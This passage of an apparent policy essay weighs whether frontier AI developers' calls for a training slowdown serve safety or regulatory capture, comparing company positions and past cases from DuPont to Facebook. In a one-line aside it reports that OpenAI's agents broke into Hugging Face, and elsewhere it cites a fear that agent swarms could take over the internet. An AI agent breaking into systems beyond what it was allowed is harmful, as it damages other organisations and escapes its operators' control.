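| Every company halves its speed | 10.5 | 9.5 | It stays at one point, which now takes two years to make up |
| Every company stops at once | 10 | 9 | It lasts as long as the rule does |

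A cap on the leader alone helps the follower. If every company slows in proportion, the leader's position in one sense improves. A follower that needed a year to reach the leader's current level needs two years at half speed, so the leader has twice as long to sell something that nobody else can match. A freeze helps the leader even more. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' fear that a slowdown would consolidate the power of the frontier developers just as many others are trying to catch up.

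The example simplifies the race. Followers learn from the leader's models, so if the leader stopped, they might need more than a year to catch up. Customers may also lose interest in the leader's product if it stops improving. Even with these complications, companies can agree on how much to slow down and still have opposite interests in how to do it.

Amodei's capability thresholds resemble the stop at 10.5 points. The leader reaches the threshold first and has to wait until its safeguards are good enough, while its rivals catch up. That should worry Anthropic's shareholders, unless they expect Anthropic to complete its safeguards faster than anyone else. A company ahead in both capability and safety could pass each threshold quickly and leave its rivals waiting.

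The effect of the 60- to 90-day waiting period depends on who has to wait. If every company near the frontier must wait after improving on its own previous model, leaders and followers slow down together. If a company must wait only when its model is more capable than any model already in use, the leader does most of the waiting. The effect of compute limits also depends on how they are set. An equal limit restricts the companies with the most chips, while limiting each company to the number it already has preserves the existing order.

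A rule that lets followers catch up may be fairer to competitors but worse for safety. Once several companies are level at the frontier, each has more reason to rush, and none can slow down without losing its place. Someone who cared only about safety might therefore choose a proportional slowdown that also happened to protect the leader. That choice alone would not show that they wanted to protect the leader.

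### Does a company's position predict its preference?

If the companies mainly want to protect their positions, the leaders should favor a slowdown and the followers should oppose it. The table shows where the main companies stood in late 2026. The venue column lists the body each company seems to prefer, though most have endorsed several.

| Company | Place in the race | First choice of venue | Commercial stake |
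|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | At the front | A national law, with an agency that can slow training | Began selling shares to the public in November; keeps its models closed |
| **OpenAI** | At the front | A national law for testing, and cooperation among developers on pace | Ruled out a public offering in 2026; needs investors to fund its growth |
| **Google** | Close to the front | A standards body that the industry pays for | Large profits from advertising; designs its own AI chips; owns part of Anthropic |
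| **Meta** | Behind the leaders | Each company | Large profits from advertising; releases some models openly |
| **xAI** | Behind the leaders | Review of new models by competitors | Belongs to SpaceX; has released older models openly |
| **Nvidia** | Supplies the racers | Each company | Sells the chips that developers use |

The pattern fits four of the five developers, all except xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google support a slower pace, and Meta opposes it. This is weak evidence because there are so few companies. If each had chosen its side by tossing a coin, at least four would have fit the pattern about 19% of the time. Smaller developers strengthen the pattern a little. The head of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, has criticized Amodei's proposal, and Cohere is much further from the frontier than Meta.

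Even a perfect match between companies' positions and their preferences would not show that position caused preference. People who believe that AI will soon be extraordinarily powerful have reason both to fear it and to build it as fast as they can. That belief could put a company in front and also make its leaders want a slowdown.

A better test is whether companies changed their views when their positions changed. In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training if its safeguards were not ready. Self-protection is a poor explanation for that promise, because Anthropic was well behind OpenAI and had no lead to protect. OpenAI's history fits the self-protection theory better. It proposed an international authority with power over deployment when it was the clear leader, and now asks for a milder body when Karpf thinks Anthropic is beating it "at its own game". But the Trump administration's hostility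 to international regulators could also explain the change.

Meta's positions fit the theory both when it led a market and when it trailed. Zuckerberg asked governments for new internet rules in 2019, when his company dominated social networking and could pay for compliance more easily than any startup. In AI, where Meta trails, he wants each company to set its own pace. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, sees Zuckerberg's September post as an attempt to keep Meta from "being stymied in catching up". The motive is plausible, but the comparison with 2019 doesn't prove it, because rules about harmful posts and elections are quite different from a limit on research.

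A lead might explain why three companies at or close to the front all want to slow down, but it can't explain why they disagree about who should be in charge. One centers its plan for pacing on a federal agency, another on cooperation among developers and the third on an industry-funded body.

Commercial interests explain some of what a company's place in the race doesn't. Nvidia isn't in the race, but it has a stake because it sells chips. Meta cannot recall the models it releases openly, so a law that let an agency withdraw a dangerous model would be harder for Meta to follow than for Anthropic. Google could lose some of its own lead under a slowdown and still profit from its share of Anthropic, so its interests are harder to infer from its place in the race.

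Going public could make a company either more or less willing to slow down. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, connects the slowdown to investors, who may not be attracted by a plan to spend billions on ever larger models. If all the leading developers slowed down, each could spend less without falling behind the others, which would benefit even a company that gained nothing on its rivals. Karpf, however, points out that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". A delay would have been a costly way to show his concern. A company may also find it harder to give up growth once it has shareholders to satisfy.

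Cowen suggests watching what companies spend on computing, because spending, unlike statements, costs real money. In September he found that the race to invest in compute was intensifying. This counts against the idea that the leaders wanted a slowdown mainly to save money, and it suggests that none of them was yet planning on a long one. It doesn't show that they were lying about safety, because developers order chips and build data centers years ahead, and a company that expected a short slowdown would still want them afterwards.

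### Why does Musk support a slowdown?

Elon Musk is the chief executive whose position is hardest to explain. He wrote "Dario is right" within hours of Amodei's essay, even though his company xAI is behind Anthropic and OpenAI, he dislikes regulators reviewing AI models, and he has fought Altman in court.

A follower can support a slowdown for selfish reasons if it expects the leaders to do most of the slowing. Under a cap on the leader or a common threshold, xAI would gain ground. Musk's other preferences fit this explanation. If competitors reviewed new models, as he proposes, xAI would see the best ones early in exchange for showing its own. Barmann reports that he has also joined Huang and Zuckerberg in calling for an open-source future for AI, and open models help companies that are behind. But if every developer slowed in proportion, xAI would stay behind, and Musk has not said which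 kind of slowdown he would accept.

Musk may also simply be worried about AI. He was warning about it years before he had an AI company to protect, and he helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly for that reason. In 2024 he said that California should probably pass SB 1047, a safety bill that would have applied to xAI as well as its competitors. His record on restraint is weaker. He signed the 2023 open letter asking developers to stop training more powerful models for six months, but announced xAI that July, before the six months were over.

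Cowen's account of personal rivalry explains how someone can worry about AI and still race to build it. If Musk thinks AI is dangerous and trusts Altman least of all with it, he will want OpenAI to slow down and xAI to catch up. The same account would explain why Amodei and Altman, whose companies are ahead, would like a slowdown that kept the others behind. But this flexibility is a weakness, because if Musk had opposed a slowdown, the account could have explained that just as easily.

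Whichever explanation is correct, Musk's September post did not commit xAI to anything. Two weeks later he signed the White House accord, which doesn't limit the speed of development either. His support shows that trailing companies do not always oppose a slowdown, but not how much of one he would accept. A commitment to a waiting period for xAI would be much better evidence of that.

### The charge

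David Sacks accuses the leading companies of wanting a cartel as well as friendly regulators. In September he wrote that they should stop claiming to need antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", as quoted in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He also told them to stop pretending that METR is independent, because he thinks it is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff.

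In the column, the conservative commentator Erick Erickson expands on the accusation. He argues that audits are fixed costs that a large company can absorb but a startup cannot, while legal liability grows with the harm that a company's products do. Amodei's September essay, he notes, did not mention product liability. He adds that early investors in Anthropic also give money to groups that campaign for AI regulation. He thinks Meta is the competitor with the most to lose, since its open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones and would catch up unless Washington stepped in. He concludes that a regulatory moat is "the cheapest advantage available" to companies that have never made an annual profit.

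Erickson then discloses that he asked Anthropic's own model, Claude, to assemble the case, and that Claude wrote nearly all of it. Claude's authorship is not an admission that the case is true, because a chatbot asked to connect suspicious facts will usually connect them. The argument has to be judged on its merits.

The column is partly right. Its point about fixed costs is correct, as the $50 million example shows. Its point about liability was fair in September but is weaker now, because in November Amodei opposed giving companies protection from lawsuits in return for following the rules. The column also raises the donors' motives, but Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the two investors it names, were both funding work on AI safety years before Anthropic existed, so their concern cannot have begun as a way to protect that investment. They may have invested in Anthropic for the same reason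 they gave to the campaigners.

People who build or use open models made similar accusations before the essay. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture the regulation of AI, and warned that if they succeeded, a few companies would control the technology. Meta had an obvious interest in the argument. Small academic groups and startups that build on open models also have an interest in it, but they are easier to sympathize with because they could lose tools they can't afford to replace.

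Smaller developers object most to letting the leaders write the rules. Mills quotes Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, who argued that Amodei's plan looked like a disguised anticompetitive scheme that would let "market-dominant" companies "define the rules and safety standards". Critics have made the same complaint about the standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are reportedly planning, which might leave out small companies and open-source developers. A committee of leading companies could easily decide that its members' methods are the only safe ones, even if nobody on it wanted to harm a competitor.

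Critics on both the left and the right share this worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in a left-leaning magazine, Noah (2026) calls Trump foolish for saying that AI needs no regulation, but argues that the country should not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf thinks Amodei means what he says about the danger, but finds that all three steps of his plan benefit Anthropic, partly because the plan would make rivals adopt practices that Anthropic already has. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) argues that "capture" is too mild a word, because an industry captures a regulator that somebody else created, whereas here big business is "the father of the regulations". Stigler would probably still have called this capture, because he thought that industries often sought regulation from the beginning.

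### The reply

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, argued in September that the usual story of regulatory capture doesn't fit the chief executives' call for a slowdown. Cowen, who runs a blog with him, agrees but thinks Tabarrok overlooks the rivalry between the three executives.

Judged by Stigler's list of favors, a pause is an odd thing for a captured government to provide. It gives the industry no subsidy, sets no prices, and doesn't have to stop anyone from starting a company. Its main effect is to stop the leading developers from improving their most valuable product. An airline that wanted protection would ask the government to refuse licenses to new airlines, not to ground the newest aircraft in its own fleet.

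A company that only wanted to keep others out could also have made an easier request, such as a license that small developers would struggle to get but that put no limit on what a license holder could build. Amodei wants limits on training at companies including his own. He also asked for outsiders to have access to Anthropic's staff and systems. Those outsiders could embarrass the company and have already disagreed with it in public.

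Small developers would avoid most of this. Amodei's November framework covers only companies at or near the frontier, and SB 53 exempts small companies from its heaviest duties. A startup that adapts an existing model to read X-rays or draft contracts would not have to wait 90 days. It might even benefit, because its product would stay current for longer if the models it depended on changed less often. The fixed-cost argument doesn't apply to exempt companies either, because they have no compliance costs.

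### How well the reply works

The reply is strong against the claim that any slowdown is capture, but weaker against the claim that a particular slowdown is, because a leading company can still benefit from a restriction on its own product if its rivals' products are restricted too. The airline in the comparison might happily ground its newest aircraft if every other airline had to do the same and its older aircraft were still the best in service. A proportional slowdown would likewise restrict every company and leave the leader ahead.

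Exemptions have a similar limit. They protect companies that don't plan to reach the frontier, and those companies don't threaten Anthropic or OpenAI. A startup that tried to catch up would lose its exemption just as it became a serious competitor. Meta and xAI are too large to be exempt. A small company could also suffer despite being exempt, for example if a law stopped Meta from releasing the open model that the small company's product relied on.

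Nobody can yet prove regulatory capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. No federal law limits the pace of AI, so critics cannot point to a policy that the companies have changed. The companies' efforts to influence Congress are easy to document, but the two sides disagree about what public-interest standard to judge the results against. Much of this argument depends on how dangerous the next models will be. Someone who shares Amodei's fear that a swarm of agents could soon take over the internet would expect a regulator acting in the public interest to impose a waiting period. Mills reports that some security experts find that forecast far-fetched, and anyone who agrees with them will see a waiting period as a burdensome restriction that most clearly benefits the leading companies.

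The charge is most convincing against a standards body run by the leading companies, since they could shape tests around their own methods without slowing down. It is also a good reason to scale compliance costs to a company's size. The charge is least convincing against a capability threshold that the leader would reach first. The waiting period falls between the two because Amodei's outline could be drafted as either kind of rule. If Anthropic accepted a version in which only a model more capable than any already in use had to wait, it would be choosing to let its rivals catch up, and Sacks's explanation for its behavior would no longer fit.

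## What other industries wanted, and what they got

We can still only guess who would gain from an AI slowdown, but older industries have had rules for years, and researchers have measured some of the results. In each of the five cases below, the industry first came under pressure, and then at least some of its companies asked for rules, though seldom the ones they feared.

| Industry | Threat | Venue it favored | Market leader | What followed | Who gained |
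|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC makers, 1986 | Strict American limits | A global treaty | DuPont | The Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Large producers with substitutes |
| Airlines, 2012 | Europe's carbon market | The UN aviation agency | None | A cheap global scheme, 2016 | Long-haul airlines |
| Cigarette makers, 2000 | Lawsuits and hostile regulators | A federal agency, under a negotiated law (Philip Morris only) | Philip Morris | A federal law, 2009 | Probably Philip Morris, for a time |
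| Nuclear operators, 1979 | Closure after an accident | Their own institute | None | Peer inspections beside federal ones | Most operators |
| Facebook, 2019 | Privacy laws and calls for a breakup | National laws on a common model | Facebook | European laws, but no general federal one | Unclear |

### DuPont and the ozone treaty

In 1974, two chemists suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs were then the standard chemicals in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). The company argued that regulators could safely wait two or three years for better science, and pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or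 the environment.

DuPont soon learned that a rule in one country could put that country's producers at a disadvantage. American consumers and regulators turned against CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s, while European governments let their own producers carry on. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20% of the world market as a result. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organize an alliance of producers and users to resist them. Public interest faded and the Reagan administration disliked new rules, so DuPont also stopped funding its research on substitutes. Falkner (2005) notes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that the company had spent about $70 million on them.

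The threat returned in 1985, when British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. EPA officials began saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs concluded that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted, and in September 1986 the company publicly supported a global limit. It wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA wanted ten. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut by the end of the century and also applied to DuPont's European competitors. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont preferred this compromise to a domestic law forcing a faster phaseout.

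The big chemical companies expected to gain because CFCs no longer earned much, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price. Small producers, especially in developing countries, could not make the substitutes. But DuPont's plan only partly worked. Electronics manufacturers, its most profitable remaining customers, found ways to clean circuit boards with water or to avoid cleaning them. Falkner reports that world consumption of the CFC they used fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. German refrigerator makers switched to hydrocarbons after a Greenpeace campaign. In 1990 Congress taxed the extra profits on the remaining CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes.

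DuPont's motive is still in dispute. The company said it followed the science. In March 1988 it went beyond the treaty and promised to stop making CFCs, nine days after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. One of its executives told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Earlier that month, however, DuPont had refused a request from senators to honor its old pledge. Greenpeace's hostile case study, *Du Pont*, quotes the refusal and argues that the chemical industry had always planned to control the market for replacements. A DuPont manager was later franker about the business, telling MIT Sloan Management Review for *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". Twenty years later, DuPont also backed a phaseout of HFCs, which it had sold as a replacement for CFCs.

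The most convincing explanation, from Maxwell and Briscoe, is that new science made strict rules likely and DuPont then saw that it could profit from them. European producers could read the same research and still held out for continued growth, so the science alone can't explain what DuPont did. Profit alone doesn't explain the timing, because DuPont had identified substitutes in the late 1970s and dropped them when the threat of regulation faded.

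Anthropic and OpenAI have followed a course similar to DuPont's, moving from conditional pledges to support for limits after an alarming event. But DuPont had a safer replacement that limits would force customers to buy at ten times the price, and no AI developer has one for frontier models. DuPont was also giving up a mature product with thin profits, whereas a developer that accepts limits on training gives up improvements to its best product. If the limits are real, the developer's request is therefore better evidence of sincere concern than DuPont's was.

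The Montreal Protocol's later history should encourage people who want an international agreement on AI. The treaty began with a partial cut in CFCs, and in 1990 governments tightened it to a complete phaseout by 2000. This was possible because substitutes were available and officials could measure CFCs in tonnes. An AI treaty could also start small, although AI capability is much harder to measure.

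### Airlines and the UN agency

In 2008 the European Union decided to bring aviation into its carbon market, where companies must hold an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit and the total number of allowances falls over time. From 2012 the rule was to cover every flight into or out of Europe, including those of foreign airlines. The airlines preferred the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets technical rules for flying. ICAO dates its work on emission charges and trading to about 1995, but by 2008 it had still not adopted a global scheme.

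Foreign governments took the airlines' side. FlightGlobal reports that 23 countries besides the United States, including China, India and Russia, called the European rule a violation of their sovereignty and agreed to coordinate any retaliation. Russia said it might stop European airlines from flying over Siberia. In November 2012 the EU "stopped the clock" by exempting flights to and from other continents while ICAO negotiated. Congress still passed a law to keep American airlines from complying.

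The campaign group Transport & Environment blames much of this on lobbying by the American airlines' trade body. *The Conflict over Aviation Emissions* (Vihma and van Asselt, 2014) attributes the dispute more to power politics than to the details of the scheme. The small size of the charge supports this view. Allowances were cheap in 2012 and airlines received most of theirs for free, yet governments threatened a trade war. They probably cared more about the precedent of one bloc taxing everyone's flights.

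IATA, the airlines' main global association, then endorsed a worldwide scheme, but only "as opposed to a patchwork" of national and regional measures, as Transport & Environment's *Airlines' call for global emissions deal not convincing* points out. ICAO agreed on a scheme, called CORSIA, in 2016. Airlines buy credits from climate projects elsewhere to offset emissions above a baseline, now 85% of the 2019 level. Brazzola (2026), in *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy*, calculates that CORSIA covers only about 60% of international aviation emissions. The credits cost $10 to $22 a tonne, compared with €66 to €93 for a European allowance.

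The costs differ by more than those prices do. Suppose the world's airlines emit as much as they did in 2019, and one of them emits 100 tonnes on a route. Under CORSIA, it would have to offset the 15 tonnes above the baseline, which would cost $150 to $330. Under the European system, it would need allowances for all 100 tonnes, which would cost €6,600 to €9,300.

No airline led the world market, so what each one gained from the exemption depended on where it flew. Long-haul carriers gained most, while airlines that flew mainly within Europe kept paying. This may be why easyJet and Ryanair used to favor extending the European rule to long-haul flights, which would have cost their rivals more than it cost them. Brazzola reports that both have reversed their position, and that Ryanair wants flights within Europe exempted too.

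She also notes that the industry regarded CORSIA as inadequate until recently, but began asking governments to strengthen it as Europe was deciding whether to end the exemption. IATA repeated the request in October in *Ten Years on from CORSIA Agreement, Governments Must Strengthen the Global Framework* (2026). By then the European Commission had proposed charging departing flights of up to about 5,000 kilometers, starting in 2029. According to GreenAir News, this would cover flights from Frankfurt to Istanbul or Dubai, but not flights to the United States, China, India or Brazil. The American government objected anyway, and Middle Eastern countries challenged the plan at an ICAO meeting in November, according to *European emissions proposal faces Middle East pushback at UN aviation agency* (Lampert, 2026).

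The temporary exemption is still in force after fourteen years. This is the best historical support for the suspicion that a company can ask for a global rule to avoid a nearer one. But ICAO agreed on a scheme only after Europe threatened to act alone, so the threat achieved something, even if the result was weak.

When Europe tried to charge foreign airlines, their governments retaliated. An American waiting period for AI would restrict mainly American developers and place no burden on Chinese ones. China would therefore have no reason to retaliate, but it would also feel no pressure to negotiate, unless it wanted to encourage the Americans to keep waiting.

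### Philip Morris and its regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, and Philip Morris fought the claim to the Supreme Court. In February 2000, weeks before the Court ruled in the industry's favor, the company announced that it wanted the FDA to regulate it, according to *Thank You for Regulating* (2009), an article in the *Administrative Law Review*.

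Philip Morris faced legal threats besides the FDA. In 1998, according to Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks*, it and other cigarette makers settled lawsuits by the states for about $200 billion. The next year the Justice Department sued the industry for racketeering. The company could at least help negotiate the terms of a new federal law. Its public reasons for supporting one were that the country lacked national standards for making cigarettes and that counterfeits put honest sellers at a disadvantage, according to Convenience Store News' *Philip Morris Affirms Support of FDA Measures*. A lawyer for its parent company, Altria, also hoped that supporting the bill would give Philip Morris a reputation as the most responsible cigarette maker.

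Philip Morris's rivals saw the bill as a threat. Investor's Business Daily put the company at about 51% of the American market in 2009 and Reynolds American, the next largest, at about 28%. The bill restricted advertising and made new products harder to introduce, and a challenger needs both to win customers from an established brand like Marlboro. In Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, a Reynolds spokesman called it "the most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades".

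President Obama signed the law in June 2009 and presented it as a victory over the tobacco industry. The next morning Philip Morris announced on its home page that it supported federal regulation, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'* (2009). The law let the FDA set standards for cigarettes and restrict their marketing, but didn't let it ban them or remove all their nicotine.

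Public health advocates disagreed about Philip Morris's motive. Some believed the company had changed its mind for legitimate reasons. PR Watch's *The Untold Story* argued that Philip Morris would never support a law that didn't help its profits, and that whatever helped its profits would be bad for public health. The second claim is too strong. A rule that discourages new brands can protect the market leader and still reduce smoking, which is why several large health charities backed the same bill.

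Ten years later Philip Morris still sold about half of the country's cigarettes, as it had before the law, although Americans were buying roughly 30% fewer. The law may have protected its share, or it may have changed little. It didn't protect the company from a new kind of product. The FDA did not regulate most electronic cigarettes until 2016, and a startup called Juul grew quickly in the meantime. Altria paid $12.8 billion for 35% of Juul in 2018 and lost nearly all of that money.

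Of the five cases, this one looks most like the accusation against Anthropic, since a leading company asked for a strong federal agency while its competitors complained. But the tobacco law let Philip Morris keep selling its existing Marlboros, whereas an AI model quickly loses its value if its developer can't replace it. The evidence of harm was also far more settled for cigarettes than it is for AI. Reynolds could object to the bill's effect on competition, but hardly anyone could still claim that smoking might be safe.

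### The nuclear operators' institute

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside strict standards from a federal regulator. That December, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The head of Detroit Edison explained their reasoning to other chief executives: "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". If one company had another accident, the public might demand that all of them close. The political scientist Joseph Rees named the standard study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, after that remark.

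The nuclear power industry had no dominant company. Dozens of utilities owned reactors, and most were local monopolies whose prices the government controlled, so they lost nothing by teaching one another to run a plant safely.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how it works. About 20 inspectors, some of them employees of other utilities, spend two weeks at each site every two years. INPO's president then tells the assembled chief executives each plant's score, from one to five, and any executive whose plant gets a four has to explain it on the spot. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, quote an executive who called this "management by embarrassment". The operators' mutual insurer also charges less for plants with good scores, and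 would probably drop a company that left INPO.

INPO needed time to gain this influence. Some members challenged it during its first five years, according to slides published by the think tank CSIS. Its decisive test was at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where workers were sleeping on the job. INPO began reporting serious problems there in December 1984 and kept sending letters and inspectors, but the company running the plant did not fix them. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel organized by INPO then condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

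American reactors improved greatly after the 1979 accident. Taylor and Wolak report that the reactors produced less than 50% of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns also became rarer, and the improvement sped up after the accident. Most operators gained, since they kept their plants open and could apply to run them for 20 more years. But INPO doesn't explain all of the improvement. The number of companies operating reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to 25, which put more plants under experienced managers, and new pricing rules rewarded owners whose plants ran more of the time.

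Critics also disagree about what made INPO effective. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) found that the NRC had left some "high priority" safety issues open for nearly 20 years, so the regulator behind INPO was not always strict. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, credits insurance instead. Federal law made all the plants share the cost of a serious accident at any of them, which gave each owner an interest in the others' safety. Even on this account, the government created the incentive, because Congress wrote the law.

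INPO's experience is relevant to two of the disputes about embedded evaluators. It matches the industry's salaries, which removes one of the temptations Karpf described. It also found that its inspectors were timid when the whole industry could read their reports. Rees noticed that these early reports carefully avoided blunt language. INPO then began giving each report only to the plant's owner, and its chief executive said that discussions became more candid. An AI agreement could not keep its findings this private, because rivals would need to know whether a developer was keeping its word.

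Competition is the bigger obstacle to copying INPO. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. The National Commission expected similar trouble in the oil industry, where companies feared losing secrets and breaking antitrust law. AI also changes faster than nuclear power, and a model can change more in six months than a reactor does in 20 years. The fear that united nuclear operators may be weaker among AI developers too. Electricity customers could manage without nuclear power, so every operator had reason to fear a ban. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banking, which governments consider too important to shut down. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no other developer had to close. If governments come to see AI as essential to national security, developers will have even less reason to fear being shut down over another company's failure.

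### Facebook and the rules it asked for

Mark Zuckerberg published his request for new internet rules in the *Washington Post* on 30 March 2019, when Facebook was in serious trouble. A year earlier, newspapers had revealed that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Two weeks before the article, a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, had broadcast a massacre on the site. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, had applied since May 2018, and California had passed a privacy law that would take effect in 2020. The Federal Trade Commission was preparing a penalty, which came to $5 billion that July, and Senator Elizabeth Warren had just proposed breaking up the company.

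Zuckerberg asked for rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. He wanted more countries to adopt privacy laws like Europe's, so that the rules would not vary widely between countries and states. His list did not include breaking up Facebook. The company had about 2.3 billion monthly users and said that 30,000 people worked on safety and security, more than any new social network could have employed.

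Some critics thought Facebook was trying to burden smaller competitors. Others thought it wanted governments to take the blame for unpopular decisions about speech. Zuckerberg wrote that companies should not make so many of those decisions alone, a reasonable view that also suited Facebook.

Zuckerberg got few of the laws he wanted in the form he wanted. Congress passed no general law on privacy or online content. When he brought his proposals to Brussels in 2020, the EU commissioner Thierry Breton replied that Facebook would have to adapt to Europe, not the other way round. In 2022 the European Union passed two major laws that put extra duties on the largest platforms, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue under one and 10% under the other.

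The best measurements of who gained come from studying the GDPR, the law Zuckerberg recommended as a model. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies whose technology they used for advertising and other services. In the week after the law took effect, the websites used 15% fewer of these companies for European visitors. They mostly dropped smaller ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, and the relative shares of Google and Facebook went up. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, so Facebook benefited only briefly from the kind of rule Zuckerberg was promoting.

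Meta's costliest setback of those years came from Apple, which in 2021 began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other apps. Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022, twice the FTC's penalty. The episode supports the case of small AI developers who don't want the leading developers to write the rules.

The rules Facebook wanted would have governed a finished product that billions of people used in public. Researchers and journalists could see much of the harm and argue about whether the rules reduced it. A slowdown would govern research inside companies, where outsiders see far less. Facebook could also meet most of its proposed duties by hiring more moderators and lawyers, but an AI developer would have to sit out a waiting period no matter how many people it hired.

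### Wider rules after narrower threats

Three of the cases follow a pattern in which companies facing rules from one government, or from several, sought a single set of rules covering them all. DuPont turned to a treaty when it expected strict American limits, the airlines turned to ICAO when Europe was about to charge them, and Facebook asked for a common framework when states and foreign governments had begun to write their own. Philip Morris partly fits the pattern, since it sought a federal regulator after the states had sued it. The nuclear operators are an exception. They responded to the threat of national regulation by setting up a private body.

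These cases can't show how often companies behave this way, because they are famous for what the companies asked for, and an industry that fought every rule would not be among them. But they suggest how a government can use the companies' preference. The United States kept its power to regulate CFCs while it negotiated in 1987. Europe suspended its charge on long-haul flights before ICAO had agreed to anything, and lost most of its leverage. When Europe threatened to charge the airlines again, they went back to supporting a stronger global scheme. In AI, this is an argument against overriding state laws in return for a promise of federal ones, and against postponing a national law until there is a treaty.

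### Rules that the leaders could afford

The leaders in these cases usually supported rules they could meet more cheaply than their rivals, but became less supportive when a rule threatened something they needed. DuPont accepted a limit on CFCs but fought restrictions on HCFCs, substitutes that it hoped would meet up to 40% of future demand for CFCs. EasyJet and Ryanair wanted higher costs for long-haul flights until they began to worry about their own costs.

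The leaders also misjudged what regulation would do for them. DuPont did not expect the electronics industry to manage without its chemicals, and the tobacco law did not protect Altria from its mistake over Juul. A slowdown designed to protect Anthropic or OpenAI might not do so either, particularly if a competitor found a way to build capable AI that the rules did not cover.

### A regulator behind the inspectors

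INPO's record looks better next to those of private schemes that had no regulator behind them. The National Commission gives two examples. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. Its chairman ended the program in 2008, during the financial crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed". American electric utilities avoided federal rules on toxic coal ash by offering a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

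The chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which followed a deadly gas leak in Bhopal, India, in 1984, had codes of conduct and considerable peer pressure. But a 2000 study of American chemical companies by the business researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than nonmembers. One likely reason is that membership improved a company's reputation whether or not it changed its behavior. Private cooperation can even hold safety back, as in the carmakers' alleged pact on pollution controls.

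The White House accord and the developers' contracts with evaluators resemble INPO, the nuclear industry's own oversight body, without the NRC, the government regulator that can close plants. METR can criticize Anthropic or OpenAI in public, which INPO would not have done to a utility, and public criticism may influence a company that worries about its reputation. But INPO, backed by the whole industry, spent more than two years telling Peach Bottom's managers what was wrong, and they kept their jobs until the NRC closed the plant.

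## Do the companies' lobbying and conduct match what they say?

The AI companies have not yet operated under the rules they are asking for, so researchers cannot judge them by the results, the way they have judged DuPont and the airlines. But the companies have spent several years lobbying on bills, paying for election campaigns and deciding when to train and release models. Some of these choices required them to give something up, which makes those choices better evidence of their motives than an essay is.

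### What a costly action can reveal

Economists call this costly signaling. In his 1973 work on hiring, Michael Spence showed that an employer can learn something about an applicant from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find the degree harder to earn. Similarly, a delay is evidence that a company is worried only if a company pretending to be worried would find the delay too expensive.

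Delaying a model is evidence that a company sincerely fears an accident only if the delay costs more than the goodwill it earns. Suppose a delay earns any company goodwill worth $300 million from customers, recruits and politicians, and a sincere company also values the added safety at $500 million. Sincere and insincere companies would both accept a delay that costs $100 million, but only a sincere one would accept a delay that costs $600 million. Neither would accept one that costs $1 billion, so refusing a very expensive delay doesn't prove a company is insincere.

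A sincere company should support binding rules that go against its own interests, even if they help its rivals. It should keep its promises after they become hard to keep, and the politicians it funds should want roughly what its executives say they want. It doesn't have to stop on its own, because that could make a good outcome less likely. A commenter on a post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, gives the example of a company that thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and a 60% chance in a rival's. By its own estimate, stopping alone would make the outlook worse.

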